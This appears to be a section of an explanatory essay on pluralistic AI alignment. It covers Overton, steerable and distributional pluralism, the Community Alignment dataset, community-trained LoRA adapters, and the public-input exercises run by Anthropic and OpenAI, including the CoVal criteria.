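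If disagreement remains after a discussion, a model could reflect it in its answers. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways to do so, which Peter and Devlin apply to practical cases. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their town should ban fireworks, and 60 per cent of residents favour a ban.

An Overton-pluralist model gives the range of reasonable answers, so it would set out the cases for and against. Peter and Devlin prefer this approach for a chatbot that advises voters. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Peter and Devlin suggest drawing them from sources curated by democratic institutions, trusted third parties or a group of political parties. This is workable for an election with a known list of parties, but harder for the wide range of questions people ask a general chatbot.

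A steerable model answers from a particular viewpoint. It might give a dog owner the case for a fireworks ban and a fireworks seller the case against it. This suits characters in a game, who should not all sound alike. Peter and Devlin fear that it would create echo chambers for voters. The model would also need to know the person's viewpoint, which broad demographic traits predict poorly.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in the population would. If 60 per cent of people favoured a ban, the chatbot would favour one in 60 per cent of conversations and oppose one in the rest. This is useful for simulating a survey, and the soft-label scores measure something similar. But a person who asks once would get only one side of the argument, selected by chance. Peter and Devlin reject distributional pluralism for both voters and games.

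### The Community Alignment dataset

All three kinds of pluralism require a model that can express several views, and there is recent evidence on how hard such a model is to train. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose among four replies.

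The researchers prepared three of the four replies to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was the default reply from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers focused on two scales from a long-running international survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise individual autonomy.

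People in every country varied widely. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 leading models of the time and had GPT-4o classify the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the corner that is secular and favours self-expression, which covered only 41 per cent of people's scores.

Zhang and colleagues' 41 per cent is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on both scales. People's scores clustered around the balanced reply, so many of the rest probably held moderate views, not strongly traditional ones. The main analysis also left out every choice of Llama's default reply, which may make models look less suited to people than they are. Neither point changes the finding that people varied and the models hardly did.

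This matters for training because people can only choose among the replies they see. In an example from the paper, a person tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that mentions their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all four replies are secular, religious annotators can't teach the model what they want, however many there are. Recruiting a diverse panel is therefore not enough when the replies are nearly the same.

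Developers usually obtain the options by asking a model the same question several times. Of the sets of four replies produced this way, only 15 per cent included a reply expressing traditional values, and 30 per cent included one expressing survival values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent, although the instruction didn't name either kind of value.

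They then tested whether models could learn each set of values from ordinary replies and from varied ones. Models fine-tuned on ordinary replies expressed the chosen values better than the original models little more often than chance. Models fine-tuned on varied replies did so about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Varied replies from one model also worked substantially better than ordinary replies from 21 different models.

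GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies for this experiment and judged the trained models. The results show that models can learn to favour particular values, as steerable pluralism requires, but they don't show that people would be happier with those models. A model that can take either side of a question also has no guidance about when to present both.

Zhang and colleagues published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44 per cent of their choices. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can test different aggregation rules on real disagreements. They can also study how consistent individuals are across topics, because the median annotator took part in 26 conversations.

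### Communities with their own versions

A company that trains a model on more varied preferences still decides what to do with them. Peter and Devlin argue that including more people in datasets cannot remove that power, and that communities should be able to align models themselves.

A 2024 proposal by Varshney uses a technique called LoRA. Training a whole language model is expensive, but LoRA leaves the original model unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers, called an adapter, that adjusts its behaviour. A community could train an adapter on its own preferences, and anyone running the original model could then load it.

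One of Peter and Devlin's two invented cases is a video game whose characters come from real communities. Each community would train an adapter for its own characters and license it to the game studio. If a storyline was insulting, the community could withdraw the licence. This would give it more control than a seat on the studio's advisory panel, because the studio could lose the right to use the adapter if it ignored the community's objection.

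Decentralisation should go less far in the other case, the chatbot for voters. If every party ran its own chatbot, voters might hear only what they already believed. Peter and Devlin therefore want one system for the whole country, designed with parties and citizens but overseen by a democratic institution that could settle disputes. They think taking power away from foreign technology companies is enough decentralisation in this case.

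Communities can also keep dividing. Peter and Devlin accept this for games, where a faction of bankers who disliked the standard banker could create "bankers for Bitcoin". But people on a news website talk to one another, so if each group had its own filter, some readers would see replies to comments they couldn't see. Developers may also fail to consult smaller groups. For example, combining an adapter for elderly people with one for working-class people might seem to represent people who are both, which could become an excuse for not asking them.

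Harm to outsiders is the more serious objection. Peter and Devlin concede that a community that advocates violence against others should arguably not get a platform, and that studios may have to moderate what the adapters produce. The studio would then regain some power, because it would decide what is unacceptable. The website could not reasonably let a group that enjoys insulting others choose the filter for pages that everybody reads, but it could let a group under attack choose a stricter filter for its own members, since other readers could still see the comments.

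There is no evidence yet on how well any of this works. Both cases are hypothetical. Many communities lack the money and skills to train an adapter, and all of them would still depend on somebody else's model. Peter and Devlin call for tests of how much control communities really gain. A small trial could give one community an adapter and a right of withdrawal, then record how often a studio changed something as a result.

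### What public input changed at Anthropic

AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used the Polis platform to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They turned the results into a public version of Anthropic's "constitution", the list of principles it uses to train its models.

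Many of the public's principles were not in Anthropic's own version, but according to Peter and Devlin, the company adopted only one of them in its next models, a principle encouraging respect for disability rights. The project belongs in the "consult" mode because participants could suggest principles and vote on them, but Anthropic decided which to use.

Peter and Devlin quote Young and colleagues' criticism that such exercises give companies "a degree of political legitimacy" without shifting control. Whether this is participation-washing depends on what the company told people. An experiment in collecting rules can be honest and useful even if it changes little, but the company should not then say that the public governs its model.

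### What public input changed at OpenAI

OpenAI began by paying ten outside teams in 2023, through its Democratic Inputs programme, to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They concluded that the projects shared assumptions that the teams rarely discussed, and recommended looking at other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

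In 2025, OpenAI asked people about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Each person reviewed between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably differ, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec itself.

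OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the subjects where it was most important to ask people. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the agreement may reflect that training rather than the Model Spec.

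The researchers used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But no researcher could read every response if there were many more participants.

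OpenAI's internal review then made the final decision on the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes one change the company adopted. The old text allowed "general" persuasive political content as long as it did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new text says that content for a broad or unspecified audience is allowed, even if it concerns a specific politician, party or campaign. This change clarified an existing rule but gave people little that the company had opposed.

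OpenAI did not adopt two requests to loosen the model's restrictions. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* also bars campaigns from distributing individualised messages, even when a person checks them first. Many participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it had already intended to allow this, but would wait until it had better safeguards.

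There was good reason not to treat the rankings as binding votes, because participants compared replies to individual prompts and did not have to weigh wider social effects. Someone who saw nothing wrong with one tailored leaflet may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending out ten million. But OpenAI could have explained that risk and asked them again. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new wording was what they had meant. OpenAI did at least publish its reasons for turning down the two requests, so outsiders can challenge those reasons.

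A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), used data from the same study to examine why people preferred one reply to another. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

Some of the criteria support showing several views. For a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants favoured arguments on both sides over a one-sided answer. Participants disagreed on other prompts. For one about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion required the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another required it to explain the Islamic context.

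Hitzig and colleagues published the full set of criteria and a shorter version with up to four popular, compatible ones per prompt. The short list for Senegal includes neither criterion about religion. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Its criteria are also not always easy to combine. Under its criteria for a parent who wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", the model should avoid personal opinions but also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.

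Even the full set of criteria needs an aggregation rule to produce a score. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Sixteen people who rate a criterion 5 on average therefore have the same effect as one person who writes a new criterion and rates it 10. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that other rules might be better and that no single one is correct.

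To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60 per cent of comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings first, the scores matched the averaged order for about 75 per cent of pairs. The averaged rankings were easier to predict than individual ones, partly because averaging removes careless answers and partly because it removes disagreement.

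*CoVal* reports no further changes to the Model Spec and presents the scores as a way to study models, not as training targets. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment. Because the full set of criteria is public, anyone who objects to a criterion can remove that criterion and see whether another model scores highest, but OpenAI still decides whether its models should change.
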